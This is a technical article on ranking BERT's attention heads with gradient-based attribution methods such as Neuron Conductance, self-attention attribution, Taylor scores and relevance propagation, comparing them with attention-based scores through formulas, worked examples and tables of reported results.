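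Another problem with taking absolute values unit by unit is that the result depends on how the head stores its information. Suppose a head's two units both rise from 0 to 1, and the model's output is the first minus the second. Their conductances are 1 and −1, which sum to 0, or to 2 without the signs. Another model could store the average and the difference of the two units instead, with its output projection adjusted so that it makes exactly the same predictions. Both conductances would then be 0, because the output ignores the average and the difference stays at 0 all along the path. The signed sum is 0 in both models, but the absolute sum falls from 2 to 0. It is therefore safer to sum over units and positions first, then take the absolute value of each text's total.

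Attention-based scores have no sign, so for comparison with them, taking the absolute value for each text also makes more sense than averaging signed values. A signed ranking puts a head that strongly and consistently lowers the output at the bottom, below heads that have no effect on it.

How much this matters depends on how consistently each unit pushes towards one label. In their sentiment model, Dhamdhere and colleagues found that almost every filter pushed towards only one of the two sentiments across about 4,000 texts. Within a single text, however, the filters' effects mostly had mixed signs and partly cancelled. Bouger and colleagues found a head that pushed towards both labels on harmless prompts, so heads can be less consistent than those filters.

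### Why one layer's heads don't add up to the prediction

Completeness also holds for a hidden layer, but only if everything passes through that layer. Dhamdhere and colleagues state this as an assumption, writing the model as $F(x) = g(h(x))$, where $h(x)$ is the hidden layer. The 12 heads of a BERT layer don't satisfy it, because the residual connection carries the layer's input past them. The heads and the residual connection together do satisfy it:

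$$\sum_{h=1}^{12} C_h + C_{\mathrm{residual}} = F(x) - F(x')$$

Suppose the output rises by 2.0 from the baseline to the actual input. In the fourth layer, the heads might account for 0.3 of this rise and the residual connection for 1.7, while in the twelfth, the heads account for 1.2 and the residual connection for 0.8. A head that contributes half of the fourth layer's 0.3 scores 0.15, so it ranks below a head that contributes a sixth of the twelfth layer's 1.2, which scores 0.20. Rescaling the head scores in each layer to sum to one reverses this order. A ranking of all 144 heads should use the unscaled scores, because they all measure contributions to the same change in output.

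The 144 scores don't add up to the total either. If a head in the third layer copies a word's information to another position and a head in the ninth layer moves it to CLS, the sum counts the same contribution twice.

Captum can report a convergence delta, the gap between the sum of the attributions and $F(x) - F(x')$, as a measure of numerical error. For the heads of one layer, this gap also includes the share that went through the residual connection, so it can be large even when there is no numerical error. A valid check uses the same path and number of steps on something that carries all the information, such as the input embeddings or a layer's complete output.

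### Output, baseline and number of steps

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), which tests attribution methods on text classifiers, lists eight versions of integrated gradients, made by combining two options each for the output, the baseline and the number of steps. Neuron Conductance builds on integrated gradients and involves the same three choices.

The output can be the probability of a class or its logit, the score before the final softmax. Dhamdhere and colleagues used the logit of the predicted class for their image model. A single logit can be misleading, because raising all the logits equally doesn't change the prediction. If a head adds 2 to both logits of a two-class model, its conductance for either one is 2, but it has no effect on the prediction. Shrikumar and colleagues subtract the average over all classes for this reason. With two classes, using the difference between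 the logits also cancels any change they share.

For the baseline, researchers have used all-zero embeddings, the average embedding, and the embeddings of the padding, mask or unknown-word tokens. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* argues for zeros on the grounds that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, although a vector of zeros isn't a valid input. The paper also advises checking that the output at the baseline is close to zero, or neutral.

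A baseline of zeros can be a problem in BERT, which normalizes the sum of its token, position and text embeddings before the first layer. Normalization removes the overall scale, so if the path shrinks the whole sum towards zero, the first layer receives almost the same vectors until the end. Nearly all the change then happens next to the baseline, in a stretch too short for 50 steps to sample well. Shrinking only the token embeddings, or starting the path after the normalization, avoids this.

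In *Which Neurons Matter in IR?*, Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2024) compared baselines on MonoBERT, a version of BERT that takes a search query and a passage together and classifies the passage as relevant or non-relevant. They wanted a baseline for which the model gave the two labels equal probability. Over 1,000 inputs, the average gap between the two probabilities was 1 for the original texts, 0.67 with every token replaced by zeros, and 0.21 with every token replaced by padding. Replacing only the query left the gap at 1. They chose to replace every token with padding. Using zeros instead didn't change their conclusions, but it put fewer of the most important units in the last two layers and more in the middle ones. The choice of baseline could shift a ranking of heads between layers in the same way, so the baseline should be reported with the ranking.

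The number of steps determines how accurately the sum approximates the integral. Captum uses 50 by default. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* found that 20 to 300 steps were enough to come within 5% of the correct total, but used up to 1,000 for a translation model. Makino, Asazuma and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Integration Step on Integrated Gradients*, ran the same check on BERT and RoBERTa. For BERT-large on news articles, the error first fell below 5% within 100 steps for more than 60 of 100 texts, and within 1,000 steps for 98 of them. But the error could rise again with more steps, and a few texts still had errors above 700% at 5,000 steps. The gradient was close to zero along most of the path and large only in narrow stretches, which evenly spaced steps could miss. They recommend increasing the number of steps for each text until the error is small.

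Larger models may need more steps. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) settled on 500 steps for Falcon, Llama and Mistral models and 1,000 for Qwen. A ranking might need fewer steps than exact values do. In *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025), a method for detecting tampered text, integrated gradients on RoBERTa ranked the altered words about as well with 25 steps as with more, although detection kept improving up to 100 steps. Heads could behave differently from words.

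Computation grows in proportion to the number of steps. With 50 steps, LayerConductance runs the model forwards and backwards at 51 points, so scoring BERT-base's 12 layers one at a time takes 612 of these evaluations per text. One backward pass computes the gradients for every layer, so custom code that saves them all needs only 51 evaluations per text. For 200 texts, this comes to about 10,000 evaluations, compared with 200 forward passes for an attention-based score.

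### Tests on convolutional networks

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on two convolutional networks, the image classifier GoogLeNet and a small sentiment model. Neither has attention heads or residual connections, so in both, a layer's conductances add up to the change in output.

In the preprint, they compared conductance with ablation. For each of 100 images, they took the ten filters with the highest conductance, disabled them one at a time and measured the drop in the predicted class's logit. They repeated this with other scores:

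| Score | Correlation with ablation, images | Correlation with ablation, sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Internal influence (the average gradient along the path) | 0.49 | −0.43 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Gradient × activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |

In a test that disabled one filter at a time, the simplest gradient score, gradient × activation, did better than conductance. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider this an artefact, because disabling a single filter is much like taking a gradient. Their defence is reasonable if the aim is to explain the intact model. But for predicting what happens when someone removes a single unit, agreement with this test is what matters, and gradient × activation needs only one gradient.

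Conductance did well in a test that disabled several filters together. Disabling high-conductance filters changed the predicted label after an average of 3.7 filters, and only 3 of the 100 images needed more than ten. Disabling the top ten filters by internal influence changed the label for only 5 images.

The 2019 version uses a different test, in which the researchers selected a few filters by each score and trained a simple classifier on those filters alone. Over four sets of five image labels, five filters chosen by conductance gave 68.9% accuracy, compared with 56.9% for gradient × activation and 46.5% for activation. With 20 filters, the gap between conductance and gradient × activation narrowed to 87.8% against 84.4%. On a task of sorting questions by the type of answer they require, five filters gave 86.6% when chosen by conductance and 80.6% when chosen by the next best score, internal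 influence. These results show that high-conductance filters carry useful information about the class, but they are weaker evidence of importance than ablation provides.

Shrikumar and colleagues ran a harder test on a network that recognizes handwritten digits. They reset many units at once to their baseline values and compared the resulting change in output with the sum of the units' scores. In the second layer, conductance had an average error of about 256 with either 10 or 100 steps, and a single gradient multiplied by the change in activation did equally well. DeepLIFT, an older method that passes differences from the baseline back through the network, had an error of 146 and took 15 seconds instead of 9 to 18 minutes. They warn that a single gradient may not do as well elsewhere, because it fails when units are saturated.

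### A later test on a BERT ranking model

Vast and colleagues provide evidence from a BERT model, but for single units rather than heads. They used total conductance with 100 steps to score the outputs of every linear transformation in MonoBERT, including those that produce the query, key and value vectors. They summed each unit's scores over tokens and averaged them over texts, keeping the signs. They then ranked the units separately for texts the model correctly judged relevant and texts it correctly judged non-relevant. The two lists of top units barely overlapped.

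They then set the top units to zero and measured the change in nDCG@10, a standard measure of the quality of the first ten search results. Removing the top 0.1% of units for "non-relevant", roughly 200 of them, reduced nDCG@10 by 43% on MS MARCO, the search dataset that MonoBERT was trained on, and by an average of 36% on five datasets from other domains. Removing the same number of random units from the same layers changed it by less than 1%. Removing the top 1% of units for "relevant" reduced it by only about 9% on both MS MARCO and the other datasets, and the difference was not statistically significant. The model therefore depended heavily on the high-conductance units for "non-relevant" but could mostly do without those for "relevant".

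The most important units for "non-relevant" were concentrated in the last two of MonoBERT's 24 layers, with a smaller group in layers 7 to 12. Within the attention mechanism, they were in the value vectors and the output projection, and none were in the queries or keys, which determine the attention weights. This suggests that a head's conductance in this model comes mainly from the content it passes on, and much less from changes in where it attends.

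## How do other gradient-based methods score a head?

Unlike conductance, which changes the input and records what passes through each head, other gradient-based methods keep the text fixed and measure how the output responds to changes in the heads. Self-attention attribution scales a layer's attention weights down to zero, while the Taylor score uses only the gradient at the head's actual output. Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards from the prediction and divides it among the heads by fixed rules.

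### Self-attention attribution

Hao and colleagues apply integrated gradients to the attention weights of one layer at a time. Let $A$ stand for the weights of all 12 heads in the layer, and $A_h$ for the $n \times n$ matrix of head $h$. The model runs normally up to that layer, multiplies every attention weight there by a number $t$ between 0 and 1, and continues to the output $F(tA)$. The attribution for head $h$ is

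$$\mathrm{Attr}_h(A) = A_h \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(tA)}{\partial A_h}\,dt$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying the two matrices entry by entry. The result is another $n \times n$ matrix. A large entry in row $i$ and column $j$ means that position $i$'s attention to position $j$ did a lot to raise the output. For head scores, $F$ is the probability of the correct label, so when the model makes a mistake, the scores show which heads supported the answer it should have given.

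Hao and colleagues approximate the integral by averaging the gradients at 20 points, $t = 0.05, 0.10, \dots, 1$. Every layer has its own path, so BERT-base needs 240 gradient evaluations per text, which took them about a second for 128 tokens. A head's score is the largest entry of its matrix, averaged over the texts:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\max(\mathrm{Attr}_h(A))\big]$$

At $t = 0.5$, each row of attention weights sums to 0.5 instead of 1, which a softmax can never produce. The path therefore passes through states that never occur in training or use, and the gradients there may not reflect the model's normal behaviour. Conductance has a milder form of this problem. Its half-scaled embeddings don't correspond to real words either, but the network runs unaltered at every point on the path, so its attention weights still sum to 1.

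Scaling the weights has a simple effect on the head. The value vectors depend only on the layer's input, which stays fixed, so halving the weights halves the head output. This means that self-attention attribution amounts to integrated gradients on the head outputs, starting from zero, with the result broken down by pairs of positions. Adding up a head's entries gives

$$\sum_{i,j}\mathrm{Attr}_h(A)_{ij} = \int_0^1 \sum_i o_i \cdot \frac{\partial F(tA)}{\partial o_i}\,dt$$

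where $o_i$ is the actual head output at position $i$.

The entries for all 12 heads sum to $F(A) - F(0)$, the difference that the layer's attention makes to the output. Ouyang, Chen and Epps (2026) point out in *Timing-Aware and Interpretable Self-Attention for Event-Based Wearable Task Transition Detection* that the residual connection still carries the layer's input onwards when the attention weights are zero. The model therefore still has information about the input when it produces $F(0)$. If a classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 with a layer's attention and 0.90 without it, that layer's entries sum to only 0.05.

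Ouyang and colleagues describe the method as scaling one head at a time, and they also object that the other heads stay active. Hao and colleagues' formula scales all the heads in a layer together, so this objection applies only to heads in other layers. Ouyang and colleagues' remedy in their own model was to use a single head with no residual connection around it, but someone studying a trained BERT can't do that.

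Using the largest entry instead of the sum favours heads that act through one strong connection. If head A has a single entry of 0.03 and head B has a hundred entries of 0.002, A ranks first, although B raised the output by 0.2 and A by 0.03. The maximum also ignores negative entries. A head that mostly lowers the output for the correct label can still score well because of one positive entry, and a head whose entries are all negative ranks last, whatever their magnitude.

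### The Taylor score

Michel and colleagues multiply each head's output by a switch $\xi_h$, which is 1 in the intact model and 0 when they remove the head. Their score measures how sensitive the loss $\mathcal{L}$, the error that training minimizes, is to this switch:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \xi_h}\right| = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\sum_i o_i \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial o_i}\right|$$

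The second form follows from the chain rule, because the switch scales the whole head output. Measuring before or after the output projection gives the same result, because the projection is linear.

The name comes from the first-order Taylor expansion, which extends the slope at $\xi_h = 1$ in a straight line to $\xi_h = 0$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\xi_h = 0) - \mathcal{L}(\xi_h = 1) \approx -\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \xi_h}$$

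If the slope is −0.2, for example, the method estimates that removing the head would raise the loss by 0.2. The estimate is poor if the slope changes on the way to zero. The method is fast because it needs only one forward and one backward pass per text to score all 144 heads.

Hao and colleagues write the Taylor score with the attention weights in place of the head output, and so do Guo and Sheridan. This makes it look like an attention-based score with gradients added, but the two versions are equal. Since $o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$, the gradient for one attention weight is $v_j \cdot \partial\mathcal{L}/\partial o_i$, and therefore

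$$\sum_{i,j}\alpha_{ij}\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \alpha_{ij}} = \sum_i\Big(\sum_j \alpha_{ij}v_j\Big)\cdot\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial o_i} = \sum_i o_i\cdot\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial o_i}$$

A head's Taylor score multiplies each attention weight by its gradient and sums the results over the attention matrix. The gradient depends on the value vectors, so the score does too. If a head puts all its attention on a token whose value vector is zero, its Taylor score is zero even though its confidence is 1.

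The equality holds only if one adds up all the entries with their signs before taking any absolute value. Take one position with attention weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and value vectors of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The head output is (0.8, 0.3). If the gradient for this output is (1, −2), the output times its gradient is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The three entries of attention times gradient are 0.7, −0.4 and −0.1, which also sum to 0.2. Summing the absolute values instead would give 1.2. Dropping the negative entries, as *GRAF-VLA* (2026) does for models that control robots, would give 0.7.

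Michel and colleagues take the absolute value once per text. JadAllah and colleagues, who wrote their own code for the score, calculate one value per batch of training examples. Their description could mean either of two calculations, both different from the score that Michel and colleagues defined. They may add up the products over the whole batch before taking the absolute value, which would make the score depend on which examples share a batch, or they may take the absolute value of every product first.

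Michel and colleagues also divide each head's score by the square root of the sum of the squared scores in its layer. As with conductance, this rescaling can change the overall ranking of the 144 heads, so anyone comparing rankings should report whether the scores were rescaled.

Guo and Sheridan object to any score that researchers compute only once, because removing a head changes the gradients for those that remain. They recompute their own score after every removal. It multiplies the sizes of three gradients, for the matrices that produce the head's queries, keys and values:

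$$S_h = \mathbb{E}_x\left\|\frac{\partial \|F\|}{\partial W_Q^{(h)}}\right\| \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\left\|\frac{\partial \|F\|}{\partial W_K^{(h)}}\right\| \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\left\|\frac{\partial \|F\|}{\partial W_V^{(h)}}\right\|$$

Here $\|F\|$ is the overall size of the model's output. The score measures sensitivity to the head's parameters, not how much the head contributed. Because the score is a product, one small factor makes it small. For example, if a head puts almost all its weight on the previous token, small changes to its queries and keys barely alter its attention. Two of the three gradients are then close to zero, so the head would score near zero even if the model relied on the information it copies.

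### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Relevance propagation starts with the score of the predicted class, which is treated as the total relevance, and distributes it backwards one layer at a time. Each unit's relevance goes to the units that fed into it, in proportion to their contributions. If a unit has a value of 5, with 4 from one input and 1 from another, those inputs receive 80% and 20% of its relevance. If the contributions are 6 and −1, the shares are 120% and −20%. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, much as completeness fixes the total attribution in integrated gradients.

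Voita and colleagues used this method to score the heads of their translation model. They started from the logit of the model's top choice for the next word and stopped at the encoder layer they wanted to study, ignoring non-linear activation functions. They summed relevance over each head's units, normalized it over the heads in the layer, and averaged it over all the words the model generated. Because of the normalization, the scores can rank heads only within a layer.

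The proportional rule works for sums, but a Transformer also multiplies attention weights by value vectors, so the method needs a rule for dividing the credit between them. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) treats the attention weights as constants, so all the relevance goes to the value vectors. It does the same with the factor by which layer normalization rescales its input. Both operations are then linear, and the procedure reduces to multiplying each activation by its gradient in a model with those quantities frozen. For a head, this is the same calculation as the Taylor score, except that it uses the frozen model, takes the class score as the target and omits the absolute value.

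Freezing the normalization factor matters because scores based on an ordinary gradient add up to almost zero at layer normalization. Layer normalization cancels any change of scale, so multiplying all its inputs by 1.01 leaves the output practically the same. The sum of each input times its gradient measures the effect of this kind of change, so it must be close to zero. As a result, the signed Taylor scores of the 12 heads, the residual connection and a bias cancel almost completely in every BERT layer. The Taylor score can still be used to estimate the effect of removing one head, but it can't be read as that head's share of the prediction.

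Freezing the attention weights leaves out any effect a head has on where later heads attend. Suppose a head in the fourth layer affects the prediction only by changing which token a head in the seventh layer attends to. Holding the seventh layer's attention weights constant removes this effect from the calculation, so the fourth-layer head scores zero.

AttnLRP, a version of LRP from 2024, instead gives half the relevance to the attention weights and half to the value vectors. But *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that splitting products in half makes the result depend on the order of multiplication. For example, if $2 \times 3 \times 4 = 24$ is computed as $(2 \times 3) \times 4$, the three numbers receive 6, 6 and 12, but if it is computed as $2 \times (3 \times 4)$, they receive 12, 6 and 6. Both orders compute the same function,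 and removing any given number has the same effect in both.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* compares both versions' token scores on BERT-base with the effect of masking one token at a time. For short film reviews, the average correlation was 0.52 with frozen attention weights and 0.22 with AttnLRP. For longer reviews, the two were almost equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. Because these results are for tokens, they are only indirect evidence for freezing the weights when scoring heads.

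In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) give changes in attention some of the credit for a prediction. They start from the vector that represents the predicted word and send it backwards through a linear approximation of a large language model. At each head, they combine separate paths through the queries, keys and values, with weights that sum to one. Scoring every head takes one forward and one backward pass. However, the user has to choose the three weights, and approximating the softmax means the scores no longer add up exactly to the prediction.

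A second text can also replace zero as the point of comparison. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of sentences about one person giving something to another, in which the two names swap roles. It multiplies the change in a component's activation between the two sentences by a coefficient from relevance propagation instead of an ordinary gradient. The paper compares the results with the effect of actually inserting the other sentence's activation. For the feed-forward networks of GPT-2 Large, replacing the gradient raised the correlation with that effect from 0.006 to 0.956. The advantage was smaller for attention outputs, so the figure is better evidence of gradients failing in feed-forward networks than of how well the method scores heads.

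### A layer-wise variant from 2026

Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026), in *LIG*, use integrated gradients on one layer of BERT-base at a time and borrow from relevance propagation the idea of passing contributions through the network in stages. To score the heads at position $j$, they move all 12 head outputs there in a straight line from a baseline to their actual values, while the residual connection stays fixed. The target is the distance that the layer's output vector $z_j$ moves:

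$$g(t) = \|z_j(t) - z_j(0)\|$$

The method then divides each head's attribution by the total, so that the 12 shares sum to one. It needs no classifier, so it also works on a BERT that hasn't been fine-tuned. But it measures only how much a head changes a vector, so a head that moves the vector a long way gets a large share even if the rest of the model doesn't use that change.

Suzuki and colleagues tested on 1,700 sentences whether multiplying separate attributions for the attention step and the rest of the layer matched a direct attribution for the whole layer. For the head outputs, a baseline of zeros did about as well as a baseline of the output each head would give if every token had the same vector as token $j$, and the average mismatch differed by at most about 0.001. The baseline for the token vectors entering the layer mattered much more. The test checks whether the attributions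 are consistent with each other, and doesn't establish that heads with large shares are important to a prediction.

### One product, different scores

The methods can give different scores even in a very small network. Let two hidden units compute $h_1 = x$ and $h_2 = x^2$, with output $F = h_1 h_2$. The output rises from 0 at the baseline $x = 0$ to 1 at the input $x = 1$.

For conductance, the input moves from 0 to 1, and the hidden units follow as $h_1 = t$ and $h_2 = t^2$. The gradient for each unit is the value of the other one, which gives

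$$\mathrm{Cond}^{h_1} = \int_0^1 t^2 \cdot 1\,dt = \frac{1}{3}, \qquad \mathrm{Cond}^{h_2} = \int_0^1 t \cdot 2t\,dt = \frac{2}{3}$$

The second unit gets more credit because most of its growth comes late, when $h_1$ is already large.

Integrated gradients on the hidden units moves both from 0 to 1 in a straight line, so $h_1 = h_2 = t$, and each gets $\int_0^1 t\,dt = 1/2$. Halfway along, both units are at 0.5, which no input can produce, since $x = 0.5$ gives $h_2 = 0.25$. With Hao and colleagues' 20 points, the estimate would be 0.525 each. Gradient times activation uses only the end point, where both gradients and both activations are 1, so each unit gets 1.

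| Method | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients on the hidden units | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Gradient × activation | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Relevance propagation with $h_1$ held constant | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last row treats $h_1$ like an attention weight and $h_2$ like a value vector.

Setting either unit to zero removes the whole output, so gradient times activation predicts the effect of each removal exactly, but its scores count the output twice. Any method whose scores sum to 1 must underestimate the effect of removing at least one of the units. Scaling one unit at a time, as in Ouyang and colleagues' description of self-attention attribution, would also give each unit a score of 1. Heads in the same BERT layer add their outputs instead of multiplying them, but later layers multiply attention weights by value vectors, and both depend on those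 outputs, so similar disagreements can arise in a real model.

### The choice of target

Published scores disagree partly because they are computed for different quantities. For a model with two classes, let $g$ be the correct label's logit minus the other label's, and let $p$ be the correct label's probability. A small change in $g$ changes the probability by $p(1-p)$ times as much, and the loss by $1-p$ times as much in the opposite direction.

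| Probability of the correct label | Logit difference | Probability | Loss (absolute value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.0099 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.0099 | 0.99 |

If a head has the same effect on the logit difference in every text, a Taylor score based on the loss gives about a hundred times more weight to a text the model gets badly wrong than to one it gets confidently right. Heads that are active mainly in mistakes can therefore rank highest. A score based on a single gradient of the probability gives both texts very little weight and gives the most to texts where the model is uncertain. Self-attention attribution also uses the probability, but it adds up gradients along a path. Even when the final prediction is confident, that path can pass through less certain predictions, where the gradient is larger.

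The choice of target also matters in practice. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) ranks combinations of a head and a relation between words by the gradients of several losses. It compares the rankings with the change in accuracy when the researchers raise the head's attention to the related word to 0.99. A max-margin loss, which depends on the gap between right and wrong answers, gave the best ranking for most of the models and language phenomena. So when two methods rank BERT's heads differently, it is worth recomputing both rankings with the same target before blaming the methods.

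| Method | What it varies | Path | Usual target | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | Input embeddings | Straight in the embeddings, usually curved in the head outputs | Class logit or probability | Keeps it |
| Self-attention attribution | All attention weights in one layer | Straight line from zero | Probability of the correct label | Signed entries, but only the largest counts |
| Taylor score | One head's output | None, one gradient at the actual value | Loss | Absolute value for each text |
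| Relevance propagation | Nothing, it divides the output backwards | None | Logit of the predicted class or word | Keeps it |
| Layer-wise integrated gradients (2026) | All head outputs at one position | Straight line from a baseline | Distance the layer's output vector moves | Signed shares that sum to one |

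## How closely do attention and attribution rankings agree?

No published study appears to have ranked BERT's heads by both attention weights and Neuron Conductance. Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on networks without attention heads, and Vast and colleagues applied it to single units of a BERT model. The evidence on agreement comes from related attribution methods, mostly relevance propagation and integrated gradients on the attention weights. Two of the comparisons score heads. In a translation model, attention weights and attribution scores agreed reasonably well. In one layer of BERT, they tended to rank the heads in opposite orders, though there are reasons to doubt those figures. The other comparisons score pairs of tokens rather than heads.

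### Measures of agreement, and what chance would give

Spearman's rank correlation compares the two ranks of each head. If $d_h$ is the difference between head $h$'s ranks and there are $n$ heads with no ties, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_h d_h^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Kendall's tau uses pairs of heads. It counts the pairs that both scores put in the same order ($C$) and the pairs they put in opposite orders ($D$):

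$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

BERT-base's 144 heads make 10,296 pairs, so a tau of 0.4 means that the two scores order 70% of the pairs the same way. Both measures run from −1 for exactly reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones, and average 0 for unrelated rankings. (A researcher who treats low entropy as a sign of importance has to flip its sign first.)

Top-$k$ overlap counts the heads that appear among the first $k$ in both rankings. Two random top-$k$ lists from $n$ heads share $k^2/n$ heads on average, which is about 1.4 when $k$ is 14 and $n$ is 144. Two such random lists share four or more heads about 3% of the time.

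Correlation and overlap can lead to opposite conclusions. If two rankings are identical except that the heads in places 1 to 14 have swapped with those in places 15 to 28, Spearman's correlation is 0.99 and Kendall's tau is 0.96, but the top-14 lists have no head in common. If both rankings instead have the same top 14 in the same order, with the other 130 heads in random order, the overlap is perfect but Spearman's correlation is only about 0.26. The first kind of agreement would be good enough for pruning the least important heads, and the second for explaining predictions. A comparison should therefore report both measures.

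The order of the unimportant heads is often mostly noise because their scores are close together. *Attention Meets Perturbations* (2020), which compares attention with gradients for words, gives this as a reason to use Pearson's correlation instead of Kendall's tau. Pearson's correlation uses the scores themselves, so small differences among low scores hardly affect it, but a few extreme scores can dominate it.

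The choice of ranking method can matter in practice. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* also checks how well a head's average attention to a related word predicts how strengthening that attention affects accuracy. For the language model EuroLLM 1.7B, the Pearson correlation was 0.05 and the Spearman correlation was 0.18. Among the cases where strengthening the attention improved accuracy, Pearson's was 0.16 and Spearman's was −0.14.

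Two head rankings can have a statistically significant correlation and still agree only weakly. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) found positive correlations between the head rankings for every pair of tasks in a language model with 66 billion parameters, all with p < 0.01. But the more heads a model has, the smaller the correlation needed to reach that threshold. With BERT's 144 heads, a Spearman correlation of about 0.21 is enough, which is too weak for one ranking to be a good substitute for the other.

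Whether an overlap counts as high depends on how much overlap would be expected by chance. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) uses a routing-based method to pick ten heads per task from a model with 1,024 heads, then counts how many are among the 100 heads whose ablation changes the loss most. Over nine tasks, the count was 31 out of 90 for one version of the model and 46 for another. Random selection would have given 8.79 on average, so even the lower count, a hit rate of 34%, is about 3.5 times the chance level.

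### Agreement about depth

Two scores can correlate strongly across all 144 heads without agreeing on a single layer, as long as both tend to rise or fall with depth. Here is a small example with two layers of three heads:

| Layer | Head | Rank by attention | Rank by attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | A | 1 | 3 |
| 11 | B | 2 | 2 |
| 11 | C | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | D | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | E | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | F | 6 | 4 |

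Within each layer, the attribution ranking is the exact reverse of the attention ranking, so Spearman's correlation is −1. Over all six heads, it is 0.54, because every head in layer 11 has higher attention and attribution scores than every head in layer 2. With 12 layers of 12 heads arranged the same way, the correlation over all heads is 0.99.

Real layers overlap, so the effect in BERT would be smaller, but both kinds of score vary with depth. Heads in BERT's middle layers attend heavily to SEP, so their confidence scores are lower if SEP is excluded. In Vast and colleagues' model, the units with the highest conductance were concentrated in the last two layers. Depth can also hide agreement. If an attention-based score peaks in the middle layers and conductance peaks in the last ones, the correlation across all heads could be close to zero even though the two scores rank the heads within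 each layer the same way.

The remedy is to compute the correlation separately for each layer and then average the results. A single layer provides little evidence, because with 12 heads a Spearman correlation has to reach about 0.59 in either direction to be significant at the usual 5% level. The average over 12 layers only has to reach about 0.17. Within-layer correlations also stay the same if a researcher rescales the scores in each layer, as Michel and colleagues do.

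Depth affects top-k overlap too. If both methods put all of their top 14 heads in the last two layers, they are choosing from 24 heads, and random choices would share about 8. An overlap of 8 would then show only that both methods favour the last two layers, even though it is far above the 1.4 expected from random choices among all 144 heads. That agreement may still be useful to someone who wants to know which heads matter, but ranking later heads higher would provide the same information without computing either score.

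### Confidence and relevance in a translation model

Voita and colleagues compared an attention-based score with an attribution score for each of the 48 encoder heads in an English-Russian translation model, not in BERT. They had trained the model on six million pairs of film and television subtitles. For each head, they computed confidence (the average of its largest attention weight) and used layer-wise relevance propagation to compute relevance. They displayed both scores as heat maps and concluded that relevance "agrees to a reasonable extent" with confidence.

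They gave no correlation coefficient, so the strength of the agreement is a matter of judgement. But they normalized relevance within each layer and compared heads layer by layer, so differences between layers can't have inflated the agreement.

The one clear exception was the head with the highest relevance in the first layer, which had low confidence. Voita and colleagues found such a dominant first-layer head in all four models they examined, and it always attended to the rarest words in the sentence. In the subtitle model, for sentences that contained a reasonably uncommon word, the head put its largest attention weight on the rarest token 66% of the time and on one of the two rarest 83% of the time. A head can do this with low confidence because its largest weight only has to exceed the others. If a head always gives the rarest of 20 tokens a weight of 0.24 and each of the others 0.04,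 it picks out the rarest token every time, but its confidence is only 0.24.

One exception among 48 heads hardly affects a correlation, but it is a serious error for someone who wants to know which head matters most in each layer. Choosing heads by confidence would have missed one whose relevance was far above that of the other heads in its layer.

Much of the agreement may also come from one type of head. The heads that point to a neighbouring word were largely both the most confident and the most relevant. Such heads are rarer in BERT, where Clark and colleagues found only nine out of 144 that put more than half of their attention on the previous or next token. If neighbouring-word heads account for most of the agreement in the translation model, the agreement could be weaker in BERT.

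### Commonsense links in BERT

Figures in *On Commonsense Cues in BERT for Solving Commonsense Tasks* (Cui, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) allow a comparison of heads in BERT itself, although that was not the study's aim. The study used a BERT-base model fine-tuned on CommonsenseQA, a set of questions with five possible answers each. Each question has a central concept, such as "bird", and the correct answer is a related concept, such as "countryside". The model takes the question with one answer at a time and selects the answer with the highest score.

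For each head, Cui and colleagues measured the attention from the words of each answer to the central concept in the question, and noted which of the five answers had the strongest link. They then counted how often this was the answer that the model chose. A head that links concepts at random would match the model's choice 20% of the time. They repeated the procedure with self-attention attribution in place of the attention weights. These are the results for the 12 heads of the top layer, on 1,147 questions:

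| Head | Match using attention (%) | Rank | Match using attribution (%) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.00 | 6 | 51.61 | 2 |
| 2 | 49.17 | 4= | 27.46 | 9 |
| 3 | 32.00 | 12 | 49.17 | 3 |
| 4 | 41.33 | 9 | 22.93 | 12 |
| 5 | 49.96 | 3 | 31.04 | 8 |
| 6 | 45.42 | 8 | 34.26 | 6 |
| 7 | 48.39 | 7 | 33.83 | 7 |
| 8 | 54.14 | 1 | 25.98 | 10 |
| 9 | 39.67 | 10 | 36.97 | 4 |
| 10 | 38.71 | 11 | 52.14 | 1 |
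| 11 | 49.17 | 4= | 36.79 | 5 |
| 12 | 53.53 | 2 | 25.81 | 11 |

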